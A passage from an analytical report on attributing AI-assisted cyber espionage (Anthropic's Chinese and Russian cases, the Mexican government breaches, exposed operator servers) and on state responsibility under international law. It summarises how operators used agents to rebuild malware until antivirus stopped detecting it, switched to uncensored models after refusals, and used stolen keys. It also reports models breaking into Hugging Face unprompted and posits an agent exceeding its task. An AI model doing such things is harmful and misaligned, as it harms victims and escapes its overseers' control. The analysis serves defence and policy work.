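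To reach some people indirectly, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It used stolen administrator passwords to change the companies' DNS records, which tell a device what machine to contact for a web address. Guests who joined the Wi-Fi then connected to the group's servers, where fake technical messages could lead them to install malware. The group combined hotel guest records with data from the guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further.

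The operators had automated much of this with Claude. One set of agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, then rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Each rebuilt program has a new file hash, which makes hashes less useful. The provider may therefore have evidence that no single victim has, because the conversations can include several versions of a program and the instructions that connect them.

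Anthropic identified one operator as a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz". The handle gives investigators something to search for, as "cpyy" did in the Chen Ping case, but Anthropic has not published a real name or an employer. It describes the group's methods and targets as consistent with espionage connected to the Russian state, and its attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". Anthropic is more cautious here than it was about China in November 2025 and gives no confidence level, but the public evidence is better.

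| | GTG-1002 | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Chinese state-sponsored group | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian group |
| Stated confidence | High, in the announcement | None |
| Link to earlier activity | Overlaps with unnamed Chinese groups | A named group that others have studied for years |
| Indicators of compromise | Shared privately | Published |
| Outside investigation cited by Anthropic | None | Microsoft's, of overlapping activity |

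The published indicators let other companies look for the same malware and servers. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded the September publication, and contrasts its indicators and detailed case analysis with OpenAI's reporting. ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis and so has a commercial reason to advertise its findings, says it had identified and classified the malware weeks earlier. Such comparisons are possible only when the provider describes the malware well enough for others to recognise it. They confirm that the malware existed outside Anthropic's records but don't establish who wrote it, because malware may contain no sign of its author.

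### How independent Microsoft's findings are

Microsoft (2026) had described the hotel operation, which it called CaptiveCrunch, on 31 July, about six weeks before Anthropic's report. It attributed the operation to Storm-2945, a cluster it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had its own evidence, because it makes the security software on many victims' computers and runs the service that many victims use to sign in.

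Microsoft and Anthropic give similar technical descriptions. Microsoft found malware that posed as a Windows component called "Cloud Sync Service", with a control panel labelled "CloudSync Console". Anthropic lists a program called "CloudSyncSvc" among the group's tools. Both companies also describe malware that stops a victim's security software from updating. They probably examined some of the same tools, although they gave them different names and neither published a full comparison.

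The link to Midnight Blizzard is less certain than the link between the two investigations. Microsoft bases the Midnight Blizzard link on the group's similarities with Storm-2372, an earlier cluster within Midnight Blizzard. Both the group and Storm-2372 used device-code phishing, in which the intruder starts a login to the victim's account and persuades the victim to approve it by entering a code on a genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft also cites how the group collected email, how it approached people through messaging apps, and significant similarities in its choice of victims. These are mostly working habits, and an impostor could copy many of them.

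Some of the habits pointed to another Russian agency. Microsoft acknowledges that the hotel operation resembled an earlier campaign by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. The security company ReliaQuest, which reported part of the activity on 23 July, also noticed a similar resemblance. According to SecurityBrief Asia, ReliaQuest declined to attribute the operation because it had found overlapping techniques but no shared infrastructure or other firm technical link. The agency involved is therefore less certain than the country. An impostor could also have borrowed from reports on both groups.

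Microsoft and Anthropic did not reach their conclusions entirely independently. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support during this investigation", while Anthropic supports its own attribution with public reporting and refers readers to Microsoft's work. Neither company explains what it learned from the other. Anthropic's records might have helped Microsoft connect the hotel operation to Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft's publication might then have supported Anthropic's attribution. In that case, counting the two attributions as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of counting the office hours and the holiday separately.

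The publication dates don't show whether Microsoft independently placed Storm-2945 within Midnight Blizzard, because the companies were cooperating before Microsoft published. It would help to know when Microsoft first made that judgement and whether it had any of Anthropic's material by then. If Microsoft reached it from its own data, the agreement between the companies would be much stronger evidence.

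Both companies also depend on the older attribution of Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. For the whole claim to be true, GTG-20006 and Storm-2945 must be the same group, Storm-2945 must belong to Midnight Blizzard, and Midnight Blizzard must belong to the SVR. If each of these had an independent 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 73 per cent. The third is probably the firmest, since two governments support it. A firm attribution of an established group therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a new cluster that resembles it.

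Despite these doubts, Anthropic's records added two things the other investigators lacked. In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the intruders had got into so many Wi-Fi networks, and suspected that they had access to services the networks shared. Anthropic could report that the intruders had broken into the Wi-Fi companies and used administrator passwords.

The records also showed more clearly whom the group was targeting. ReliaQuest saw traffic from finance, law, health care, energy and retail companies passing through the compromised networks, and concluded that the intruders wanted corporate travellers' accounts. Anthropic found a particular interest in people associated with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Evidence from the victims' networks can make everyone on a hotel's Wi-Fi look like a target, but the operators' instructions can separate intended targets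 from bystanders. This helps attribution because an interest in Ukrainian drones fits Russian intelligence much better than an interest in travelling lawyers does. However, Anthropic has not published the instructions, so outsiders have only its description of them.

### Officers, contractors and freelancers

Even if both attributions are right about the country, neither case establishes who employed the operators. An intrusion that benefits a government may be the work of its own officers, of a company under contract, or of people who steal information first and look for a buyer later. The government may know nothing about this last kind of intrusion until someone offers it the files.

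These arrangements can overlap. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF) traced QTFY to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a private company founded in 2018. The company had business relationships with two MSS units and with larger Chinese security firms. Former soldiers at the company used their connections to obtain contracts and subcontracts for work against critical infrastructure. Members of the group also traded in software exploits and access to victims' networks through freelance brokers.

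A group like this could break into one network because a customer had asked it to, and into another hoping to sell the access. It might use the same office, servers and AI account for both. A subcontractor might not know which agency was the final customer, in which case its conversations with an AI model could not identify that agency.

QTRouter, a QTFY product, hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through commercial proxies, rented servers and hijacked household devices. The FBI, NSA and CNMF found from details in the traffic that both QTFY's staff and Chinese government personnel in several places had used it. If an AI provider found that a suspicious account regularly connected through QTRouter, it would have good reason to suspect someone linked to QTFY or its customers, provided it could exclude the innocent owners of the hijacked devices. But it could not tell from this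 whether that person was an official or a company employee.

The overlap that Klein mentioned might be of this kind. Shared infrastructure can mean that one group carried out two operations or that two groups bought the same service. Anthropic may know which explanation is right for GTG-1002, but it has not published enough for others to tell.

The agencies describe the connection cautiously, calling QTFY "China-linked" and the company behind it one that enables cyber operations. Their timeline runs from a scan of the US Department of Energy in May 2018 to a scan of an election system in June 2026, and includes the theft of data from more than 300 organisations in 2024. It does not identify a customer for any of these operations. After years of investigation, the agencies could establish that the company did business with the MSS, but they did not publicly connect any particular intrusion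 to a particular order.

The same gap remains in both of Anthropic's cases. "State-sponsored" could describe an MSS officer or a contractor the MSS paid, but it would be misleading for someone who stole the data on their own initiative. "JackPoterz" could be an SVR officer or a hired specialist, and Anthropic has published nothing that makes either more likely.

### Evidence that would close the gap

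To identify an employer or a customer, investigators need evidence that distinguishes between the possibilities. A contract, a payment or a message assigning the work could do this, as it could for the Hunan students in GTG-10007.

A contract that named the victim before the intrusion began would be strong evidence that a government ordered it. Payment after the theft would be weaker evidence, because the government might have bought data from someone it had never hired. A general contract for security research would establish a business relationship, but not whether the contract covered this intrusion. For example, FBI, NSA and CNMF mention that the Chinese hacking company i-Soon had two contracts with one of QTFY's MSS customers in 2019. Those contracts alone would not show that the MSS had ordered any particular i-Soon operation.

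Such evidence can shift an attribution much more than another detail about working hours. Suppose investigators would find a contract naming the victim in 40 per cent of cases in which a government had ordered the intrusion, and something resembling one in 1 per cent of cases in which it had not. The likelihood ratio would be 40, which would raise the probability that a government ordered the intrusion from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. This assumes that the contract is genuine. Failing to find a contract would matter much less, because investigators would find none in 60 per cent of cases in which a government had ordered the intrusion.

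A provider can make this search easier even if it has no evidence of an order. Its records may show exactly when an operator first named a target and which files the agent copied. An intelligence service could look for an instruction shortly before that time, or for the same files later on a government network. A connection from an official's computer to the operator's server just after the theft would also be useful, although it might show only where the files went.

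For GTG-1002, Anthropic could improve the public evidence without revealing its most sensitive material. It could name the earlier groups whose infrastructure overlapped with GTG-1002's, say whether anyone else used that infrastructure, and give the dates and time zone of the operators' activity. It could also let an outside team examine the undisclosed evidence, much as OpenAI had CrowdStrike check its findings about the Hugging Face intrusion. That team could then say publicly whether the evidence justified high confidence in a Chinese state connection.

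## Intrusions that providers see only in part or not at all

Anthropic could investigate the Chinese and Russian campaigns because the operators used its models and the company noticed. If an operator runs a model privately, no provider has a record. If the operator divides the work between providers, each provider's record may cover only part of the operation. When the operator reaches a model through another company, the record may belong to a company nobody has thought to ask. If the operator uses a stolen API key, the record may point to an innocent customer.

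### Models on private machines

People have altered many open-weight models to remove their safety restrictions. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". Those models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. This figure doesn't measure criminal use, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly and many people have harmless reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. But there are far too many downloads for investigators to follow up each one.

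Investigators who learn that an intruder used an open-weight model still have to find out where it ran. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' parameters and also sells online access to the models. If the intruder used DeepSeek's own service, the company may have the prompts, but American or European investigators would have to obtain them from China. If the intruder rented computers to run the model, the rental company would know who paid but might never have stored the prompts. If the intruder owned the computers, the only copy of the prompts may be on them.

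CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that used DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" with ARTEX, a free framework for running several hacking agents together. That wording suggests a hosted service but doesn't establish one. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations and broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike judges that the group is linked to China, but neither CrowdStrike nor the press coverage cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

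An operator may also switch to an unrestricted model after another model refuses. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, describes a Spanish-speaking operator who spent a long time trying to persuade a restricted model to find weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The operator then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. The operator's AI agent then copied one app's database, which contained more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records. If the first model was hosted, its provider's records might contain only a series of refusals, and the provider could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had stopped the operation.

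### One operator and two providers in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, a lone operator used Anthropic and OpenAI models in a series of intrusions into Mexican government systems. The operator broke into ten agencies and a financial institution and stole more than 150 gigabytes of data, according to Paganini's *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (2026). The operator sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Barrientos's *Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Breach Multiple Government Agencies* counts nine agencies, and reports that Claude accounted for 75 per cent of the attack commands and that GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 intelligence reports.

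This division matters for attribution because attack commands can show which systems the operator entered and how, while questions about the stolen data are more likely to show the operator's motive. Suppose the thief who used one provider's model to copy the shipping company's contracts then asked another provider's model to list the customers whose contracts were about to expire. The first provider would have evidence of a theft with no clear purpose, and the second would have what looked like ordinary sales research. They could connect the two by comparing file names, times and network addresses, but only if one of them had a reason to ask the other.

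The public statements about the Mexican case are hard to reconcile. According to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), OpenAI said it had identified the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. Yet GPT-4.1 apparently produced thousands of reports. Both could be true if OpenAI meant only the requests it recognised as hacking, since a request to summarise a table of records looks much like office work. Or one of the accounts may be wrong.

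Gambit Security, an Israeli company, rather than either provider, brought the case to light. It was testing new ways to look for intruders when it found publicly accessible evidence that included long conversations with Claude, according to heise online's news report on the intrusions, *Claude*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. OpenAI also banned the operator's accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Gambit could see how the operator had divided the work because it had found the operator's own material.

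Even the name of a tool may not show which company to ask for records. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes intrusions into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into companies in Taiwan. Claude Code ran the commands and kept the sessions going, while the model DeepSeek-v4-pro did the reasoning. Claude Code is a program on the operator's computer, and people can connect it to other companies' models. If every request went to DeepSeek, Anthropic may have no prompts from these intrusions.

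### Access through another company

Many people use a model through a company that buys access from the provider. A Russian-speaking ransomware gang called Aur0ra reached a model through Cursor, a programming assistant owned by SpaceX. Satter, reporting for Reuters in August 2026, describes 28 chat sessions in which the gang used Cursor's agent to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. Gambit found that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic probably received the requests as part of Cursor's traffic, in which case Cursor, rather than Anthropic, would have the user's name, payment details and network address. An investigator might need records from both companies.

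Resellers are less likely to help. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through a proxy service in China that could fall back on other AI tools. The provider's customer is the proxy, and one account may carry requests from many unrelated people, as with the reseller that Anthropic found serving more than a dozen customers. The proxy's owner may know which customer sent each request, but may keep no records or have good reason to avoid foreign investigators.

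Some resellers also lie about which model they are selling. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole the customers' Anthropic login details. If one of those customers had been a hacker, the hacker's computer would have contained settings and notes that referred to Claude, but Anthropic could have searched its records thoroughly and found no matching requests.

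Large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google also sell access to other developers' models, and may hold the retained data themselves. An intruder who takes over a customer's cloud account can use those models at the victim's expense. CrowdStrike (2026) reports a 171 per cent rise in criminal activity aimed at the cloud. That figure covers password theft and cryptocurrency mining as well as the abuse of language models, so it doesn't measure how often intruders used a victim's cloud account to run hacking agents.

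### Stolen keys and innocent account holders

Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters had stolen a company's key from one of its software suppliers, then used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The attackers broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity-checking company. Anyone who traced those attacks only as far as the account would have blamed the company whose key was stolen.

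The activist who attacked European political parties used only stolen keys for a month. Their software searched public files for exposed keys and spread its requests over several of them, which mixed the requests with the owners' normal traffic. Each account therefore contained only part of the campaign, which targeted 42 organizations and got into at least 14 of them. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the hackers Cisco studied also appeared to be using compromised business accounts instead of paying for their own.

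A stolen key makes the account details misleading, but the content may still identify the thief. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, a French speaker known as "frkoo", used a stolen key to continue building a shop for stolen payment cards, with a web address that imitated the French national police. Because the shop was frkoo's own project, investigators could look for the same domain name and aliases elsewhere. They can also ask where the owner had stored the key, because the logs there may show who took it.

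A guilty customer can also claim that their key was stolen. The provider could check whether the hostile requests came from the customer's usual network, used the same saved notes as the customer's ordinary work, or began suddenly from somewhere new. None of these checks is conclusive, since a thief who controls the customer's computer can use its network and files. Investigators would be sensible to treat the account holder as a witness until something other than the use of the key links them to the intrusion.

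### Records on the intruders' own servers

Cisco Talos found that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave logs of prompts on the machines that run them, so providers do not have the only copy of an agent's work. Anyone who gets access to such a machine may be able to read the instructions, results and agent's notes without asking a provider.

CrowdStrike did this with four groups that had attacked organisations between May and August 2026. All four had left the servers they used for AI open to the public web. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. One group, which worked in Spanish and English, targeted Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organisations. It used one agent to direct each attack and another to carry it out. The Chinese-speaking group that reached Claude through a proxy compromised government targets in Brazil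 and Colombia.

The other two groups, which spoke Russian and Indonesian, were less skilled but also broke into several targets with publicly available software. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that the budget for tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge, limited the scale of such campaigns more than engineering complexity did. This helps explain why stolen keys are attractive.

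An operator's server may hold requests to several companies and to a private model, so it can fill gaps that no single provider could. A provider's deletion schedule doesn't affect it. Investigators can also give a provider exact text from the server's logs to search for, much as they would with a canary, which can help the provider find the right account. In another campaign, Unit 42 could read the session logs because the agent itself had started a file server in its home directory. That agent ran mainly on DeepSeek, so an American provider might have had few records of it.

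These files are easier to fake than a provider's records. The operator can change the dates, remove conversations or plant notes in another language, then leave the server open for researchers to find. A provider that still has the original calls can expose a forgery, but if the model ran privately, there may be nothing to compare the files with. Hunt.io's researchers found attack notes in Simplified Chinese and a group of servers in Hong Kong. They considered this consistent with operators in China but did not name a group, which seems right because an impostor could easily produce both.

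The list of victims can complicate such a judgement. Hunt.io found a second campaign by a Chinese-speaking operator, with different servers and tools. According to *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), the targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the historical archives of Taiwan's Kuomintang party. Those would interest Chinese intelligence, but the most extensive intrusion was into the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. The foreign ministry's logs would not have shown the Fengtai intrusion.

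Even genuine files can leave it unclear whether AI contributed to an operation or whether the work was authorised. Cisco Talos found AI conversations on the servers of a Turkish-speaking operator who had installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines, but the conversations did not show that AI had helped build or install them. Another collection held 64 sessions by a Brazilian who tested websites for weaknesses. Some of the work looked like legitimate consultancy, but in one session the operator had the agent try about 1.9 million passwords. The researchers could not establish that a client had authorised the work.

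### Why provider reports cannot give a rate

Governments can't use provider reports to work out what share of state cyber operations use AI, because a provider can detect only operations that use its own models, detects only some of those, and has no count of the rest.

Suppose states carry out 1,000 cyber operations in a year and 100 of them use a particular provider's model. Half of those 100 are careless and half are careful. The provider detects 40 per cent of the careless operations and 4 per cent of the careful ones, so it finds 20 careless operations and 2 careful ones. The table shows two very different scenarios in which this could happen.

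| | Little use of AI | Widespread use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use this provider's model | 100 | 100 |
| Use only other AI models | 50 | 600 |
| Use no AI | 850 | 300 |
| Share of all operations that use AI | 15% | 70% |
| Operations this provider detects | 22 | 22 |

The provider would find the same 22 operations in both worlds, so its report would not help readers tell the two worlds apart. The report would also overstate carelessness among the provider's own users, because about 91 per cent of the detected operations (20 of 22) are careless, compared with half of all 100. If the provider found 44 operations the following year, readers might think that states had doubled their use of AI, when the provider might only have become better at detecting operations.

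Publication narrows the record further, since Anthropic included only its most notable cases in the September report. A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. In February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not yet seen state groups or propagandists gain breakthrough capabilities from AI. Google also investigates intrusions, so it sees more than the use of its own models, but it could have missed a group that ran a private model and left ordinary traces on its victims' networks.

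Records from exposed servers may not be representative, because they come only from groups that left a server open. Those groups may be careless in other ways or less likely to work for an intelligence service. A better estimate of how often state intrusions involve AI would take intrusions that investigators had found by other means, chosen without regard to AI, and check each one for signs of its use. This would still miss undiscovered intrusions, and the evidence at the victim might not show whether a person or an AI agent carried out the work.

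### What governments cannot see

Policy researchers Egan and Nie (2026) argue in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* that GTG-1002 was unusually visible. Anthropic caught it because the operators used a platform where the company had its own investigators. The US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities, and one provider's report cannot show what happens on other platforms. The problem is worst with open-weight models, because the leading ones come largely from China, trail the best models by only months, and run on anyone's computer without oversight. American officials can't expect these models' developers to cooperate as American companies do.

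Egan and Nie recall Australia's first online census, which failed within hours in 2016. Officials and the public suspected foreign espionage, but after months of work investigators found that poor preparation had left the system open to an amateur attack. Egan and Nie want an independent review board for AI incidents, with full-time experts and the power to demand evidence. Such a board could have been useful in a case like the Mexican one, where two American companies held different parts of the record. It would be much less useful against an operator with a private model, because there would be no provider to demand evidence from.

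Their prediction that providers will not see most AI-enabled attacks is plausible, but they don't estimate how many already go unseen. A good argument against it is that capable groups still prefer hosted models because they are better. CrowdStrike's four groups relied largely on Claude even though they also used DeepSeek. Cisco's researchers found mostly closed models in the logs they studied, and Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that groups aligned with Russia and North Korea have used commercial AI. The criminals who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model clearly thought a better model was worth the effort. Some operators may not mind being noticed, as Saade suspected of GTG-1002, and others may trust a stolen key to protect them.

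This evidence shows that many intruders accept the risk of using a provider, but it has the same selection problem as the provider reports. Cisco studied logs from tools that mostly connect to hosted models. A disciplined group with a private model would probably not appear in any of these collections.

The preference for hosted models may not last, either. CrowdStrike found that its four groups almost always used older models. According to Bot Mutiny, Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, explained that using older models is a common way to save money. If older hosted models are good enough for these intrusions, and open-weight models are only months behind the best, a group may soon be able to avoid a provider's records without giving up much quality.

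## What international law requires before a state is held responsible

Even if investigators could read everything an operator typed to an AI agent, they would still need a legal rule to attribute that person's act to a state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of attribution. Technical attribution establishes facts, such as where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a government's public accusation, which may rest on intelligence and doesn't have to meet a legal test. Legal attribution determines whether the law treats the conduct as the state's own.

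A state is legally responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes to another state. Breach can be as hard to establish as attribution. Most international lawyers think no general rule forbids peacetime espionage, so even proof that a Chinese ministry had ordered the GTG-1002 campaign might not establish a breach. Governments also disagree about when an intrusion violates another state's sovereignty. Chatham House (2026) reports that no state making a public accusation over a cyber operation has yet explicitly alleged a breach of international law. Some states fear retaliation or lack the evidence, and some want to remain free to conduct cyber operations themselves.

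### When a person's act counts as the state's

The main rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's articles, *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that writes down and develops international law. Courts and governments mostly accept the articles on attribution as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. Customary law binds states because they follow it out of a sense of legal obligation. A UN survey that Chen and colleagues cite found that courts and tribunals referred to the articles in 163 cases between 2001 and early 2016.

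Article 4 covers state organs, such as an army or an intelligence service, whatever the official's rank. It can also cover a group that has no official status but depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. Article 5 covers people and companies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that the law authorises to carry out offensive cyber operations.

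Under Article 7, the state remains responsible when people in either category exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. The standard illustration is a 1929 case about Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico City. Mexican soldiers tried to extort money from him, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Nobody had ordered this, but Mexico was responsible because the soldiers had used their uniforms and barracks to do it. The rule would not cover an intelligence officer who uses official access only for private profit.

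Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. A state's sympathy, encouragement, shelter, money or tools are not enough. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, which takes more than applause. For example, when militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran became responsible for the continuing occupation after its leaders endorsed it. In 2017 Vladimir Putin spoke of the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in US elections, but Chatham House thinks that remark fell short of adoption.

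### How much control is enough

The most disputed word in Article 8 is "control". The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set out its test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the Contras' abuses American acts, because the Contras could have committed them without American control. For the abuses to count as American acts, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which they happened.

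The ICJ confirmed the test in its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment. It held that Serbia was not responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, although Serbia had supported the Bosnian Serb forces and failed in its duty to prevent the killings. The judgment requires instructions for each operation in which violations occur, not just general ones to the group. Lawyers still argue about how specific those instructions have to be.

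The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had chosen a looser test in 1999, in its case against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. For an organised armed group, it required only "overall control", which a state has if it funds, trains or otherwise supports the group and also helps to organise or plan its activities. The state doesn't have to direct each operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions. The ICJ accepted in 2007 that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict was international, but rejected it as a test of responsibility because it would hold states responsible for too much.

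Suppose a ministry pays a hacking group's bill for an AI model and helps it plan which industries to attack each month. If the group then chooses a victim and breaks in without further direction, the ministry probably lacks effective control of that intrusion. It might have overall control of the group, if the group is organised enough for that test to apply.

Chen and colleagues conclude that effective control is still the legal test for cyber operations, and they list the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland among the governments that support it. The best argument for a looser test is that states can deliberately keep their involvement just below the threshold. Chatham House describes a related argument that the current rules come from a time when proxies mostly depended on states for weapons, whereas hackers can now buy what they need. But that independence weakens the case for treating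 support as control. A group that can rent a capable AI model with a stolen card may not need a state's money, so a state that funds it may have little power over what it does.

### An officer, a contractor and a sympathiser

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign port's control system and stops the cranes for two days, in breach of international law. The provider's record contains the operator's instruction to the agent to find the crane controllers and shut them down on a particular date. Article 8 is about an instruction from the state to the operator, and either instruction can exist without the other.

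If the operator is an intelligence officer, the claimant does not have to find an order from the officer's superiors. Articles 4 and 7 make the state responsible for what the officer does in an official capacity, even if the officer disobeyed orders. The logged instruction would show that the officer meant to stop the cranes, and the rest of the conversation might help to establish whether the officer was acting in an official capacity. A request to write a report for a superior would suggest official work, whereas a ransom demand payable to the officer's own account would suggest private crime. The claimant would still have to prove that the operator was an officer, which Anthropic's published evidence on the Chinese and Russian campaigns does not settle.

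*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) quotes the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of cyber law by independent experts, on operations that start from government computers or report back to them. That link alone is "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State", because someone else may have hijacked the computers.

If the operator is a contractor, the claimant has to show either that the law gave the contractor governmental authority or that the state instructed, directed or controlled this particular operation. The logged instruction can't prove either alone, but it is very useful alongside the contract. If the state asked in the contract for the cranes to stop on the 14th, and the log shows that the contractor entered the same target and date on the 12th, the two documents together are strong evidence that the state instructed the operation.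 If the contract mentioned only research into port software, the log might instead show that the contractor went beyond it.

The record could also contain direct evidence of effective control. If an official approved each important step, as people did in the GTG-1002 campaign, and could have stopped the operation at each one, the record would show control of the specific operation, which the ICJ requires. An assignment that the contractor pasted into the conversation would also help, but the contractor could have invented it to impress a customer or implicate a government.

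An unpaid sympathiser's record would normally be evidence against state responsibility. It might show that the sympathiser read about the port in the news, chose the cranes and asked the agent for help, without anyone suggesting the attack. The state would not be responsible even if its officials had praised such attacks beforehand, unless it later adopted this one. It would be responsible if an official had privately asked for the attack, even without payment. The sympathiser could still face prosecution. The International Criminal Court, for example, can try people for war crimes committed by cyber means without attributing their acts to a state.

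### When the agent does something nobody planned

Now suppose the operator told the agent only to copy the port's shipping schedules, and the agent stopped the cranes while trying to get access. This is realistic, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Legal scholars disagree about whether an action the operator didn't order can relieve the state of responsibility for the harm.

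In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility*, Haataja generally treats an agent as a tool that pursues a goal people gave it. His example is Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 hacking contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. Its strategic decisions often surprised its developers, but they had set its goal and built its abilities. If an official uses such a tool, the test under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility is whether the official acted with apparent state authority, even if the tool exceeded its instructions.

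The answer is less simple for a contractor who falls only under Article 8, because Article 7 doesn't apply. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 attributes unauthorised conduct to the state if the conduct was "really incidental to the mission", but not if it clearly went beyond the mission. The Tallinn Manual applies this to a company that attacks one country's industrial systems for a state. The state is also responsible for the damage if the malware accidentally spreads to a third country, but not if the company takes the malware and uses it against someone else. Haataja would treat an AI agent's mistakes like the accidental spread, because they come from how people programmed the agent for the mission. On that view, the state would be responsible for what happened to the cranes if it had instructed the contractor to break in.

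Boutin, in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the premise that states can act only through human beings. If an operator has no real influence over what a system does, the operator's conduct may be a poor basis for attribution. Boutin therefore looks to the commanders and officials who chose the system, set its limits and decided to deploy it, and finds no gap in responsibility for present systems. If a future AI develops beyond human control, its connection to any human act might be too weak for attribution. Boutin considers treating such an AI as an agent of the state under Article 8, but is wary of implying that the AI is an independent legal actor.

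In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta objects that Boutin makes attribution depend on causation, although the International Law Commission did not. He also reports other scholars' views. Paola Gaeta thinks a state official's decision to deploy even a fully autonomous system is enough for attribution. Jaemin Lee argues that the words "organ" and "entity" could include an AI to which a state has delegated authority, while Magdalena Pacholska accepts that this would be new law. Gupta finds no basis for treating an AI this way in the Commission's articles, which were written about human conduct, and would rely instead on a state's duty to prevent harm.

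Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, proposes a test of reasonable foreseeability. Under this test, a state that deploys an AI tool without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision should be responsible for harm it could have predicted, including harm from known ways of manipulating the tool. Only very sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes a structural "accountability vacuum" that exists because the law of armed conflict assumes human operators and the rules for online platforms exclude states.

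The view that deployment is enough seems right for the agents people use now, because somebody starts them, gives them a goal and connects them to the internet. Part of the disagreement comes from combining the question of whose act it was with the question of whether the act breached a rule. If an intelligence officer launches the agent, the launch is an act of the state. Whether the stopped cranes make the launch unlawful depends on the rule. Under the Commission's commentary, intention is irrelevant unless the rule itself requires it, and Haataja thinks a violation of sovereignty does not require it. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs is harder to apply to an accident, because it forbids coercion.

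Foreseeability would make provider records more valuable, because they could show whether the operator had told the agent to stay away from the cranes, whether the agent had warned of the risk, and whether the operator let it continue after an earlier surprise. The US military academy's Lieber Institute (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop on AI-enabled cyber operations. Most of the workshop's conclusions favour existing law, though some participants wanted to revisit them as the technology changes. Participants also warned that commanders may struggle to predict what these tools will do. A state could use that difficulty as an excuse, but it could also be a reason not to deploy the tool.

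### How much proof a court would want

International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four that scholars commonly identify.

| Standard | What the evidence has to do |
|---|---|
| Prima facie evidence | Support the claim well enough to stand unless the other side rebuts it |
| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the evidence against the claim |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim highly probable |
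| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no room for rational doubt |

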